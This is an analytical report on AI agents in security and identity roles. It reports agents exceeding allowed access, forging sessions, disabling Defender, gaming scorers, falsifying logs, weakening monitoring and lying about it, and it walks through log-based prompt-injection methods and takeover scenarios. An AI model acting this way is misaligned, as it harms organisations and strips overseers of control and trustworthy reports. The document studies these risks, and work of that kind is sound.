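An AI agent's speed probably matters less for the damage itself than for the steps that lead to it, because people with scripts already destroy things at machine speed. If Muneeb Akhter deleted 96 databases in 56 minutes, he averaged one every 35 seconds, and a short script could have done it faster. An agent is faster than a person at reading an error message, finding another route and trying again. These steps slow down a human intruder in an unfamiliar system and give defenders time to respond. Fast activity can also be easier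 to spot, so an agent that makes small changes over six months may stay hidden for longer, though it gives up most of its advantage in speed.

Employees and AI agents also differ in memory. Employees build up knowledge of an organisation and take it with them when they leave. In 65% of the 26 cases for which Keeney and colleagues had information, the organisation hadn't changed its shared passwords when someone left. This helps explain why former staff carried out so many of the attacks. An AI agent that has lost its credentials has no home computer from which to try a colleague's password. The former employee, the most common saboteur in the study, therefore has no close equivalent among AI agents, unless an agent has kept a spare credential or someone has forgotten to close one of its accounts.

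Many agents also begin each task remembering only what the surrounding software has saved. This makes a long secret plan harder to carry out, and staff can read the saved notes. However, an agent doesn't need to remember a plan if training has given it a steady tendency to act in a certain way. For example, each copy of an agent could slightly loosen a detection rule whenever it had the chance, even if it had no record of what the other copies had done.

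### The case for treating AI as automation

The opposing view is that an AI agent is automation, and that the administrators who run it are accountable for what it does. Companies already have scripts that could destroy every file on a server, and they don't call those scripts insiders. If a script deletes the wrong folder, the company asks who wrote it, who tested it and who approved its permissions, and it can ask the same questions about an AI agent.

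This view usefully keeps responsibility with people who can change something. A manager who calls the agent an insider might start to blame it for its mistakes, as they would a dishonest employee, and overlook the colleague who gave it too much access. The view also discourages measures that make sense only for people. Martin and Mercer don't argue for this view, but their doubts about whether AI systems have intentions or can be meaningfully accountable give it some support.

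Someone can be accountable for an agent without controlling what it does. In Patel's story about the "AI analyst", the firm could have named someone responsible for the agent, yet nobody had decided that it should query the payroll records. The same is true of human staff. A company can hold the shift lead responsible for what the night analyst does, but the analyst is still an insider. Martin and Mercer point out that there is no agreement about who should answer for an AI system's actions, but a new law settling that question would not change how the agents behave.

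A company can test an AI system and manage it like other software if the people who set it up can predict what it will do, text that it reads can't easily redirect it, and it behaves the same way at work as it does in tests. The first condition matters most. If the system doesn't meet these conditions, the company needs to watch what it does with its access, as it would with a trusted employee. Accountability and consciousness don't decide between these two views. The number of copies and their speed don't either, since a faulty script can also run on 1,000 laptops at once.

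Microsoft's automatic attack disruption is closer to automation because it can take only a few kinds of action, while an AI agent with the night analyst's credentials is closer to an insider. The difference depends on permissions as well as the model. If an agent can only read sign-in logs and write a verdict in a ticket, its administrators know the limits of what it can do directly, even if they can't predict the verdict. If the same model can disable accounts and run scripts on laptops, they no longer know those limits.

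## Do AI systems misuse the access they are given?

AI agents sometimes misuse their access, with or without manipulation by an outsider. Most of the evidence comes from tests of agents doing jobs other than security or identity management. In the few studies of AI that sorts security alerts, attackers could often mislead the model. One of these studies found that the model also closed many alerts about attacks when nobody had manipulated it.

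### Why security agents are exposed to prompt injection

Any AI agent that reads text from strangers is at risk of prompt injection. An attacker targeting an agent that books travel has to guess which web pages it will visit and plant instructions there. A security agent is easier to reach because its job is to read whatever intruders leave behind.

The intruder doesn't need an account to get text into the logs that the agent reads. Suppose someone enters a sentence instead of a user name on the sign-in page at Maria's company. The sign-in fails, but the identity provider records what the person typed, and the log-collection system copies the record to the store that the agent searches. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out that outsiders also choose the names of the files they request from a cloud service and the text their software uses to identify itself. The agent can't skip these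 parts of a log entry, because they often contain the evidence of the attack.

A language model receives its developer's instructions and the log entry together as text, and must separate instructions from data. Developers can mark the log entry as untrusted, but its contents may still influence the model. Conventional detection rules don't have this weakness. A rule that counts failed sign-ins counts each one whatever the user name contains.

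The planted text doesn't have to look like an instruction. An intruder could name a malicious program to suggest it is part of an approved repair. The name is a false claim about the program, and both human and AI analysts have to weigh such claims all the time.

### Planted text in logs

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) measured how often planted text changes a model's answer. They generated artificial log entries showing common attacks and added text to one field of each. They then asked GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old OpenAI model, to label each entry, summarise it or recommend a response. They tested each of these three tasks with four kinds of planted text and four levels of defence, making 48 combinations that each included 120 malicious entries.

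Plain orders to ignore earlier instructions never worked when the model was labelling entries, and orders disguised as encoded data never worked on any task. Text that falsely claimed to come from someone in authority worked much more often, as did text that imitated the formatting around log entries so that the attacker's words looked like a finished verdict. The table shows how often each succeeded.

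| Task | False authority, no defence | False authority, strongest defence | Imitated formatting, no defence | Imitated formatting, strongest defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label the entry | 68% | 33% | 17% | 16% |
| Summarise the entry | 49% | 24% | 96% | 38% |
| Recommend a response | 34% | 20% | 39% | 10% |

The defence that worked best on average combined a warning that the log fields were untrusted with a fixed set of answers for the model to choose from. Against false authority in the labelling task, however, the warning alone cut the attack's success rate to 15%, and adding the fixed answers raised it to 33%.

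The summaries are the most worrying result for a security operations centre. When imitated formatting worked, the model rarely called the attack harmless. It usually left the attack out of the summary or described it in milder terms, so staff who checked only for wrong labels would have missed nearly all of these failures.

The figures apply to one model and artificial logs, and the attacker could not see the result and try again. They may also soon be out of date. Pandey and Bhujang built a simple simulator based on earlier research, which predicted that plain orders would succeed 92% of the time in the labelling task without defences, but the actual rate was zero.

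GPT-4o-mini could only give answers in this study, but planted text also works on agents that can act. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports that Pasquini and colleagues planted text in system records that IT management agents read, and that these attacks succeeded 90% of the time on average against agents built on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. In another of Goel's scenarios, an agent built on the newer GPT-5.1 acted outside its task in nine of ten runs after reading instructions planted in a software project's files.

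Suppliers may have tested their products more thoroughly than this, but they don't always publish the results. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) notes that Microsoft's published work on Guided Response, an AI feature for handling incidents, doesn't report how well the feature withstands text that attackers have written into the logs.

### Gemini as an alert analyst

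Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, ran a more realistic test of the night analyst's job. He used what Google has published about its own systems to simulate a large technology company, then carried out 26 types of attack on it. Conventional software combined the warning signs into alerts. Either Gemini 4 or the smaller Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, both Google models, then decided which alerts to close and which to pass to an analyst.

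Even when nobody tried to manipulate them, both models dismissed real attacks. The conventional software had detected 39 attacks. Gemini 4 closed every alert for 12 of them, and flash-lite did so for 17, so an analyst working from the remaining alerts would not have known about those attacks. The models also removed about 90% of the false alarms, which is the reason to use them.

Canale then had another model play the attacker. This model wrote text for the parts of the records that an intruder controls, learned whether Gemini had closed the alert, and tried again if Gemini had not. The texts that worked were cover stories, such as an invented reason for running a program. Fixed texts that gave Gemini orders almost never worked.

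Flash-lite closed 19 of 46 attacks without any planted text, and the attacker got it to close 56% of the rest within eight attempts. Gemini 4 was harder to mislead. It closed 4 of 28 attacks without planted text. The attacker's first attempt got it to close about four more, roughly doubling the total, and the next three attempts added none.

Real intruders seldom see an analyst's verdict, so the test gave the attacker an advantage. The simulation also kept more complete logs than most companies do, which probably helped the defence. Canale's results also depend heavily on how much the model is allowed to decide. When fixed rules sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts, Gemini 4 decided on only 25 of 127 detected attacks and lost none of them. It lost four when Canale repeated the test on three new simulations.

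### A model that learned to close alerts

One of Canale's experiments bears on unintended goals. He trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, first on examples of correct verdicts and then by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce answers that score higher. He tested it on 83 alerts about types of attack that it hadn't seen in training. After the first stage, it wrongly closed 36% of them. Canale ran the second stage six times, and each time the model got worse, wrongly closing between 43% and 86%.

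The scoring may explain why. The model earned 1 point for closing a false alarm and lost 1 for closing an attack. Passing an attack to a person earned half a point, and passing on a false alarm earned nothing. If an alert has a probability *p* of being an attack, the average scores are:

- for closing it, (1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p*
- for passing it on, 0.5*p*

Closing an alert scores higher whenever *p*, the probability that it is an attack, is below 0.4. A model that only maximized its score would therefore close an alert with a 39% chance of being an attack, and few security managers would agree with that decision. The effect would be strongest for unfamiliar attacks, because the model gives those a low probability.

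Canale presents this as a hypothesis that he couldn't test directly. In a separate run, where the model had seen every type of attack in training, reinforcement learning reduced wrongful closures from 27% to 16%. Still, the experiment somewhat supports the earlier worry about an agent at Maria's company whose score depends on how few alerts stay open. Such an agent could wrongly close alerts without anyone intending it, and a test that used only familiar attacks would not reveal the problem.

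### Irregular's simulated company

Other experiments tested how agents doing ordinary office work responded when something blocked them. *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, published by Irregular in March 2026, describes three of these. Irregular, a company that works with AI developers to test their models' hacking abilities, built a network for a fictional company called MegaCorp and ran agents based on publicly available models.

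In the first experiment, a user asked for the name of the next chief executive, which was in a document that only administrators could open. One agent managed the work and another did the research, but the research agent reported that it had no access. The managing agent refused to accept this and, in some runs, ordered the research agent to attack the system. The research agent then read the source code of the company's internal website and found a secret key that the programmers had left there. It used the key to forge an administrator's session and opened the document.

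In the second experiment, a user asked an agent that ran a backup server to download a file, and the endpoint protection software, Windows Defender, blocked the download because the file was malicious. The agent tried to switch Defender off but lacked permission. It then looked through other files on the server, found an administrator's password in one of them, used it to switch Defender off, and downloaded the file.

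In the third, two agents were writing a social media post, and a user falsely claimed that managers had approved publishing a password in it. One agent refused until the other persuaded it. When a filter blocked the post, the agents sometimes hid the password in the text to get past the filter.

These experiments show that agents on ordinary tasks can gain access nobody gave them and disable a security product, but not that this is common. Irregular doesn't name the models or say how many times it ran each experiment. Its accompanying summary refers to "a meaningful fraction of runs", but according to the full report, the agent in the Defender experiment was likely to refuse, and the two writing agents refused in most runs.

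The instructions also pushed the agents to persist. Irregular told the managing agent "Do not take no for an answer!" and instructed it to have its researchers work creatively around obstacles. It told the backup agent not to accept errors for any reason. Irregular argues that developers often write such instructions because they help agents finish their work. That is plausible, but a company that gave an employee the same orders would share some of the blame for what the employee did.

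The summary's claim that there was no adversarial prompting is true only of the first experiment. In the Defender case, an attacker who had got into the company's chat system asked for the download, and in the third experiment the user lied about having approval. The attacker never told the agent to switch Defender off, so the agent made that decision itself, but a company could still see the case as partly manipulation.

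None of the agents had a security job. That could make their behaviour more worrying, since they started with few permissions and had to find a key or a password first. An agent with the night analyst's permissions wouldn't need to find either. But its instructions would probably tell it to protect the company's defences, while Irregular's agents had no instructions about security.

Irregular also cites a June 2025 Anthropic study in which agents built on 16 leading models helped with corporate espionage or engaged in blackmail in invented scenarios. The models in that study are now more than a year old, and there is now evidence about newer models from settings other than invented companies.

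### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, found that agents in one of its hacking tests had targeted real people. The agents were supposed to break into a simulated network. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models and identified 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 of those runs.

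In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It used several invented identities to pressure a maintainer to accept the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

The conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous hacking requests. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without exceeding its limits. Some agents exceeded their limits even with correct instructions. AISI hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it hadn't thought this necessary. It still can't tell how far the agents believed the situation was fictional.

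The results varied greatly between models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The 21% rate (nine of 43 runs) isn't a good estimate of how often Mythos 5 misbehaves, even in hacking tests. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used the accounts and instructions it left behind, so the runs influenced one another. The five other models had no incidents, but they had too few runs for this to be very reassuring. If they shared the 44 runs equally, each had about nine, and a model that misbehaves in a quarter of its runs would still have no incidents in nine runs about 8% of the time.

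### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest known case is the July 2026 attack mentioned earlier, in which OpenAI's agents entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym with some of their safeguards switched off. The test requires them to break into programs and retrieve a hidden code as proof.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days to reconstruct what happened. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of what the agents did, including their written reasoning, and METR took no payment.

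OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings, an agent that had decided its task was impossible set up a message board in an internal software store that other agents could reach. Within hours, more than 50 agents had posted on it and worked out how the test generated its hidden codes. About 1,200 agents used the board in the week under investigation. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reported that OpenAI had run tens of thousands of agents on the test, so most of them apparently did not use the board.

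The software store had internet access so that it could download packages, and OpenAI says the agents exploited it to send their own requests to the internet. One agent found Hugging Face credentials and later designed an upload that made Hugging Face's server return unrelated files. About 700 agents joined the attack.

In their written reasoning, the agents most often said they wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it or tamper with it. They had already found a way to cheat, and they wrongly believed that the scorer would disqualify them if it detected the cheating. Some agents wanted the answers to the test.

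The agents also tried to falsify the record of their own actions. In more than 96 of the records, an agent made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. All the examples the investigators saw were simple trials that were easy to notice. Agents altered some logs they could reach, but the investigators didn't find that the agents had changed the original records. Greenblatt adds that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. They were trying to deceive the scorer, and similar behavior could still harm a company whose alerts go to an automated system first.

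OpenAI's monitoring had raised an alert on 27 June, well before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that responders traced the suspicious activity to agents using a message board, and that the staff on call decided not to stop the test. The agents later overloaded the software store. OpenAI's security team opened an incident on 5 July, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the store, but agents had a new message board running by 8 July.

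Most of the activity came from an unreleased model that the investigators describe as highly persistent. GPT-5.6 Sol, a released OpenAI model, accounted for about 5%. The investigators didn't examine OpenAI's safeguards or the full extent of the breach. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents at all the major AI companies.

The AISI and Hugging Face cases leave little doubt that current agents can find and use credentials they were never meant to have, coordinate with other agents and interfere with logs, sometimes for days. A security agent would need much less skill to do harm because it would already hold suitable credentials. But a test in which an agent is told to break into systems is a poor guide to how often a defensive agent would misuse its credentials.

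### Agents that switched off monitoring

Two incidents at OpenAI in October 2026 are more relevant because they happened during ordinary work. ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes both. In the first, which OpenAI dates to 3 October, an agent repairing software switched off the automatic alerts to the company's security team. Someone had earlier told it not to send messages while it searched the company's chat history, and it took that as a reason to stop the alerts.

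OpenAI discovered the second incident on 6 October. An agent moving a program to a new system removed the program's connection to a monitoring tool so that the new version would match an example the agent was following. It then falsely told the user that it hadn't removed the monitor.

*OpenAI Agents Silenced Security Team Alerts, Removed Misalignment Monitor* (Kovacs, 2026) describes two coding agents, built on GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Both considered whether they should keep the monitoring and concluded that their instructions allowed them to weaken it. Neither was trying to break into anything, and nobody had planted text for them to read.

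A careless programmer could have made the first mistake and done everything in the second that came before the false answer. The false answer is harder to explain. It might have been an error, since language models sometimes give wrong accounts of what they have done, or the agent might have been hiding the change. OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation yet.

The practical problem for a company is that both agents were able to change the monitoring. They were programming, and the alerts were part of the software they were working on. An agent with permission to tune detection rules makes such changes as part of its job, so an unjustified one would be much harder to spot.

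### How OpenAI rates its own agents

OpenAI suggested that the October incidents might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning that the agents tried too hard to finish their tasks.

Before the summer, OpenAI's own records seemed to support that view. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, described a system that used one of OpenAI's models to review agents' sessions after they ended and passed suspicious ones to people. According to the website LLMBase, about 1,000 conversations raised alerts of moderate severity, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the agents. None reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserved for behaviour such as coherent scheming. Some agents tried to get around security restrictions, for example by disguising a blocked command.

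These ratings reflect what an agent seemed to be trying to do more than what its action could lead to. An agent that stops the security team's alerts because it misread an instruction isn't scheming, so it would probably not reach the top level, but an intruder would benefit just as much as if the agent had meant harm. A company deciding what permissions to grant needs to know both how likely an agent is to scheme and how much damage its misunderstandings could do, and these ratings don't measure the potential damage.

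The developer also rates its own product, using a monitor built on its own model. The ratings may still be accurate, and OpenAI disclosed the October incidents itself. But the Hugging Face case shows that such judgements can be badly wrong, since the staff on call in June had evidence of the message board and decided that the test could continue.

### How often does it happen?

Nobody can reliably say how often deployed agents misuse their access. As with the human saboteurs, there is no count of those that caused no trouble to compare with the known cases, and OpenAI's thousand moderate alerts include only what its monitor detected.

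Public incident reports often don't give enough detail to tell whether an AI agent was mistaken, manipulated or pursuing an unintended goal. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes a list of 59 cases between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents did harm that their operators hadn't intended. The list is by Manifold Security, a company that sells AI security. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version.

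The median time from the first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days. At that pace, half of the October 2026 incidents that companies eventually disclose would still be secret in mid-December, so a lack of disclosures that autumn would be weak evidence that few incidents had occurred.

There is some evidence that agents do not routinely misuse their access. All major American banks use AI agents, and Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) reported in November that no bank had yet suffered an incident like the one at Hugging Face. This evidence is weaker because banks have reasons not to disclose such incidents, and several were restricting what their agents could reach. But if agents routinely broke out of their limits in everyday use, at least one bank would probably have had such an incident.

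### Evidence from the jobs themselves

When AI agents sort alerts, the danger best supported by evidence is that they will close alerts about real intrusions. Canale's models often did this when they could act as they chose, with no attacker influencing them and no sign that they were pursuing goals of their own. His trained model is the closest example of an AI pursuing an unintended goal in a security job, but the cause was probably a badly chosen score. Neither he nor Pandey and Bhujang tested whether an agent would loosen detection rules or hide its own actions.

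An agent that responds to intrusions is more like the agents that broke through obstacles. It often encounters locked accounts, failed commands and unresponsive machines, and its instructions are likely to stress urgency. According to Irregular, both error messages and urgent instructions seem to push agents towards breaking rules. Misuse is therefore plausible in intrusion response, but the evidence comes from other settings, a backup server and an internal website.

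The evidence is thinnest for identity management. An agent that approves access has to read the requester's written reason, and cover stories of that kind worked against Gemini. An employee could also submit several requests and learn from each refusal, because applicants, unlike most intruders, always see the decision. Canale tested only an alert analyst, but his attacker could also learn from each decision, so the attacker's success rates may better indicate how an access approver would perform than how an alert analyst would.

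## What if security AI systems failed or turned against many organisations at once?

An AI agent that misuses its access will usually harm only the organisation that gave it an account. A wider failure is possible because thousands of organisations run the same software and get updates from the same few suppliers. Two such failures happened before AI agents played much part in cybersecurity. In 2020 spies gained a way into thousands of organisations and used it in about a hundred, and in 2024 a faulty update crashed millions of computers in little more than an hour.

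### CrowdStrike's faulty update

CrowdStrike sells endpoint protection software, part of which runs in the kernel, the core of Windows. There it can see every program start and every file change, but an error can crash the whole machine. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), the company sent out a configuration file at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 to gather information on possible new attack techniques. The file had 21 data fields, but the software expected 20. The mismatch made the software read memory outside its proper area, which crashed Windows.

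CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later. No attacker was involved, but Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file had affected about 8.5 million machines by then. That is an average of about 109,000 machines a minute.

The CrowdStrike outage affected less than 1% of all Windows machines. Microsoft attributes the damage to CrowdStrike's customers, many of which run critical services. CrowdStrike says its users include 298 of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue (Cho, Humphreys and colleagues, *IT Disruptions from CrowdStrike's Update*, 2024). The outage grounded flights and interrupted hospital care. The firm Parametrix estimated that it cost Fortune 500 companies about $5.4 billion (The Star, *CrowdStrike's CEO says 97% of sensors hit by outage back online*, 2024).

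CrowdStrike released new versions of its software in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. That choice didn't cover the faulty file, which belonged to a separate kind of update meant for reacting quickly to new attacks. A customer that had stayed on an older version could therefore still receive the file within minutes. CrowdStrike has since started releasing these updates in stages too, and has given customers some control over them.

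Recovery took days. Staff repaired machines by hand at first, and CrowdStrike introduced automated methods on 22 July. It reported that more than 97% of its Windows sensors (the copies of its software on customers' machines) were online by 24 July, and about 99% by 29 July. CrowdStrike calculated the 97% by comparing all its Windows sensors with the week before, although The Star's headline applies the figure only to the sensors that the outage hit. If half of all the machines had crashed, for example, 97% online would mean that about 6% of the crashed machines were still down.

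Businesses didn't always return to normal once their computers were restarted. Most airlines had recovered after the first weekend, but Delta cancelled at least 700 more flights on the Monday, about two-thirds of all cancellations worldwide that day. By then, it had cancelled more than 5,500 flights in total.

### The SolarWinds compromise

SolarWinds makes Orion, software that monitors an organisation's network and manages its devices. *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes how attackers used Orion to get into its customers' networks. The US government later identified the attackers as Russia's foreign intelligence service. They entered SolarWinds' network as early as January 2019, and in February 2020 they began adding hidden code to a file that went into Orion updates. Customers could download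 the altered updates from late March to early June. Once installed, the code stayed inactive for about two weeks, then collected information about the customer's systems, which the attackers used to decide where to intrude further.

Krebs on Security (2020) reported from a SolarWinds filing that about 33,000 of the company's more than 300,000 customers used Orion, and that fewer than 18,000 might have had a version the attackers had altered. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki and Deputy National Security Advisor* (2021), the adviser Anne Neuberger said the attackers had exploited nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. SolarWinds later estimated fewer than 100 customers. Either count is about 0.6% of the 18,000 customers the attackers might have reached.

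Part of the gap was due to luck or good practice. The Record's *SolarWinds says fewer than 100 customers were impacted by supply chain attack* explains that many customers never installed the update they had downloaded, or installed it on isolated networks from which the hidden code couldn't contact its makers. The rest of the gap was due to the attackers' choice of targets. CISA's *Joint Statement by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI)* (2021) called the operation an intelligence-gathering effort, and most of the 18,000 networks were of little use for that purpose.

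A security company found the first evidence in November 2020, about eight months after the altered updates appeared. Removing the attackers was also slow. Neuberger told reporters that the attackers had concentrated on the identity part of the network, "which is the hardest to clean up". Of 23 federal agencies that reported to CISA, six lacked the records to work out what had happened on their networks. Some agencies still had steps to complete in August 2021, and GAO warned that the attackers might still have access that nobody had found.

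### Reach and use

In both the CrowdStrike and SolarWinds failures, privileged access exposed a great many organisations to harm, but the share that suffered it differed. Nearly all of those exposed through CrowdStrike were harmed, because the file crashed machines without anyone choosing among them. With SolarWinds, fewer than one in 150 were.

The second figure offers little reassurance. GAO notes that the attackers could have carried out far more destructive operations with the access they had. They held back because they wanted secrets, and each further break-in would have raised the chance of discovery. An attacker who wanted to cause as much disruption as possible would have had less reason to hold back.

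The same distinction applies to AI agents. Suppose a developer releases a new version of a language model that wrongly treats a common kind of sign-in as an attack. Every agent that uses the model and has permission to disable accounts could start locking people out on the same morning. This would resemble the CrowdStrike outage. A model that hid its goal and waited to pursue it would be more like SolarWinds. Most of its copies would do their jobs well most of the time, so the damage so far would be of little use in estimating how much harm they could do.

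### How few suppliers there are

Cho and colleagues point out that disruption can spread further when a few providers supply the components that everyone uses. Gartner, a research firm, estimated in 2026 that CrowdStrike and Microsoft together held about 40% of the $18 billion endpoint protection market, according to IT Channel Oxygen. IDC (2023), another research firm, found that the combined share of the six largest suppliers rose from 48.7% in 2021 to 55.2% in 2022.

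These figures are probably shares of revenue, which may differ from shares of machines. They also understate how much some companies depend on a single supplier. Microsoft, which reports that it was IDC's market leader in 2024, also sells the identity provider Entra. A company that uses both Entra and Defender relies on Microsoft to decide who may sign in and to deal with intruders who get in. Market share is harder to interpret for identity providers, partly because companies often get Entra as part of a larger Microsoft subscription.

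The language models used in security products are the hardest layer to count, because suppliers don't always name the model they use. Even public reports of harm by AI agents rarely give the exact model and version. A reliable 2026 figure for how many organisations' defences depend on the same model would require information that many suppliers keep private.

A company can depend on one model without knowing it. It might use one supplier's agent to sort alerts and another's to review access requests, so as not to rely too much on either supplier. If both suppliers rent the same language model, an outage at the model's developer stops both agents. An update to the model can change how both behave, and an intruder who finds a cover story that fools one agent has a good chance of fooling the other.

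### Why a common cause matters

If 1,000 organisations each have a 0.1% chance per year that their security system fails badly, an average of one organisation will have such a failure each year (1,000 × 0.001 = 1). This average doesn't depend on whether the failures are related, but the chance of many failures at once does.

If failures at the 1,000 organisations are independent, there is a 37% chance that none fails in a given year, and the chance that ten or more fail is about 1 in 9 million. If a single cause produces all the failures, there is a 99.9% chance that none fails in a given year and a 0.1% chance that all 1,000 fail together.

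Real risks are partly shared and partly independent. Suppose one supplier protects 200 of the 1,000 organisations, and half of each customer's risk comes from faults at the supplier that would hit all 200. The other half is independent, as is all the risk to the remaining 800 organisations.

| Cause of the failures | Average per year | Chance of at least one | Chance of 100 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
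| Independent | 1 | 63% | Practically zero |
| Partly shared by 200 customers | 1 | 59% | 1 in 2,000 |
| Shared by all 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 |

Neither the average nor an ordinary year distinguishes the first two rows. Ten years of records would probably look much the same for both.

Simultaneous failures also cause each organisation to lose more service on average, because repair teams can't restore them all at once. Suppose there are 50 repair teams and each can restore one organisation in a day. An organisation that fails alone loses one day of service. If all 1,000 organisations fail together, the teams need 20 days to restore them, and the organisations lose a total of 10,500 days of service. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of this happening each year, the average loss is 10.5 days a year, compared with about one day when failures are independent, even though the average number of failures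 is the same.

Concentration can still be worthwhile, because a large supplier can afford better testing and more security staff than a small one. If moving 1,000 organisations to a single supplier cut each one's annual risk of failure from 0.3% to 0.1%, the average number of failures would drop from three a year to one. But all 1,000 could then fail on the same day, so whether the move is worthwhile depends on how well they would recover.

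### From shared failure to catastrophe

Some researchers think that a shared failure of AI systems could be far worse than an outage, to the point where people permanently lose control. Applied to security and identity jobs, the argument needs five premises:

1. Organisations deploy AI systems broadly, with power over accounts, machines and records.
2. Many copies share a goal that their developers and users didn't intend.
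3. The copies act on it at about the same time.
4. Organisations recover slowly, or can't recover at all.
5. Too few people have the skills and the access to take back control.

Most of the reasoning in this section comes from two essays, neither of which is mainly about security departments. Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems do what people intend, published *What failure looks like* in 2019. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* in 2022.

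Karnofsky's essay gives the clearest support for the premise about deployment and some support for the premise about too few people. He estimates that whoever trains the first AI system as capable as a person could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year. With so many copies, none would have to be cleverer than a human expert. He answers the objection that AI systems have no bodies by arguing that they could recruit human allies and set up servers that people couldn't easily shut down.

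The estimate depends on assumptions about how much computing power training needs, and it covers how many copies developers could run, not how many of them companies will put in charge of security. Karnofsky also largely assumes in this essay that AI systems would share goals. He asks what would happen if they worked together against people, and discusses elsewhere why they might want to.

Christiano's scenario requires less agreement among the systems. He imagines many AI systems that have come to seek influence for their own various ends, and that behave well because doing so lets them keep it. Eventually society depends on them so heavily that it couldn't recover from what he calls a "correlated automation failure". Then a shock, perhaps a war or a serious cyberattack, causes a few systems to fail. The disruption pushes others into unfamiliar conditions, and more of them find that good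 behaviour no longer serves their ends. One of his examples is an automated law enforcement system that seizes resources and resists attempts to shut it down.

In his account, the shock itself coordinates the copies, so they don't need to exchange messages. The account also supports the premise about slow recovery, but he gives no method for telling how close society is to the point where it can't recover.

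Christiano considers the objection that other AI systems would catch the misbehaving ones. He calls such defences "immune systems" and says they work only while the defender understands more than the system it is watching. If people can't keep up, the defenders must be AI systems too, and whatever made the first systems seek influence could also affect them. This point applies more directly to security work than anything else in the two essays, because an AI agent in a security operations centre is part of the immune system and already holds the tools that people would use to isolate a machine or lock an account.

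Because the argument depends on all five premises, someone who gave each a 50% chance, assuming the ones before it were true, would give the whole argument about a 3% chance. At 80% each, the result is 33%. Differences in judgement about each premise therefore produce much larger differences in the conclusion, and nobody has the data to estimate all five. The premises are also not independent. Recovery is slower when everyone fails together, as the repair teams showed, so a person who accepts simultaneous action should also raise their estimate for slow recovery.

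A serious failure requires fewer assumptions than a coordinated attack by AI systems. In the CrowdStrike outage, widely deployed software with no goals failed on many machines at once, and the world recovered. An outage would resist repair if the AI systems behind it shared goals, but that assumption has the weakest evidence. Tests and incidents have shown AI agents getting around obstacles and sometimes hiding what they did, but not copies in separate organisations pursuing one hidden aim.

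### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is a fictional story in which an American company called OpenBrain builds increasingly capable AI models. In the story, AI systems do security work and are sometimes good at it. When Chinese spies steal one of the models, a copy of an older model that monitors network traffic detects the unusual transfer and raises the alarm.

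Later the company relies on an older model, Agent-3, to help watch its successor, Agent-4. Agent-4 is misaligned and more capable than Agent-3, which can't fully follow its thinking. In one of the two endings, the company keeps using Agent-4 despite warning signs. Agent-4 builds a successor that is loyal to it, governments come to depend on that successor, and people eventually lose control.

The story is a scenario, so its events are not evidence that anything similar will happen, but it does show which parts of the argument its authors thought they needed. The takeover begins inside the developer, where one model can influence the next, and spreads outwards because people trust the result. It doesn't begin with agents in the security departments of thousands of ordinary companies.

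### When the guard and the guarded are the same model

An AI developer is a special case. Its models are valuable enough for governments to steal, and it has the earliest access to models that might protect them. But a model that helps run its developer's security may be guarding the servers it runs on, the logs of its own actions and the controls for shutting it down.

Developers have taken steps in this direction, though neither of the following cases involves a model running a whole company's security. OpenAI has used one of its models to review the sessions of its own coding agents. In October 2026, two of its agents weakened monitoring during ordinary work.

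The most capable models start work inside the developer. Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, report that Anthropic had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. During a period like that, the developer has to choose who watches the new model:

- Another copy of the new model understands it best, but may share its goals and its blind spots.
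- An older model is less likely to share a new flaw but may miss what a more capable model is doing, as Agent-3 does in *AI 2027*.
- A competitor's model is more independent, but the developer would have to show a competitor's product its most secret work.
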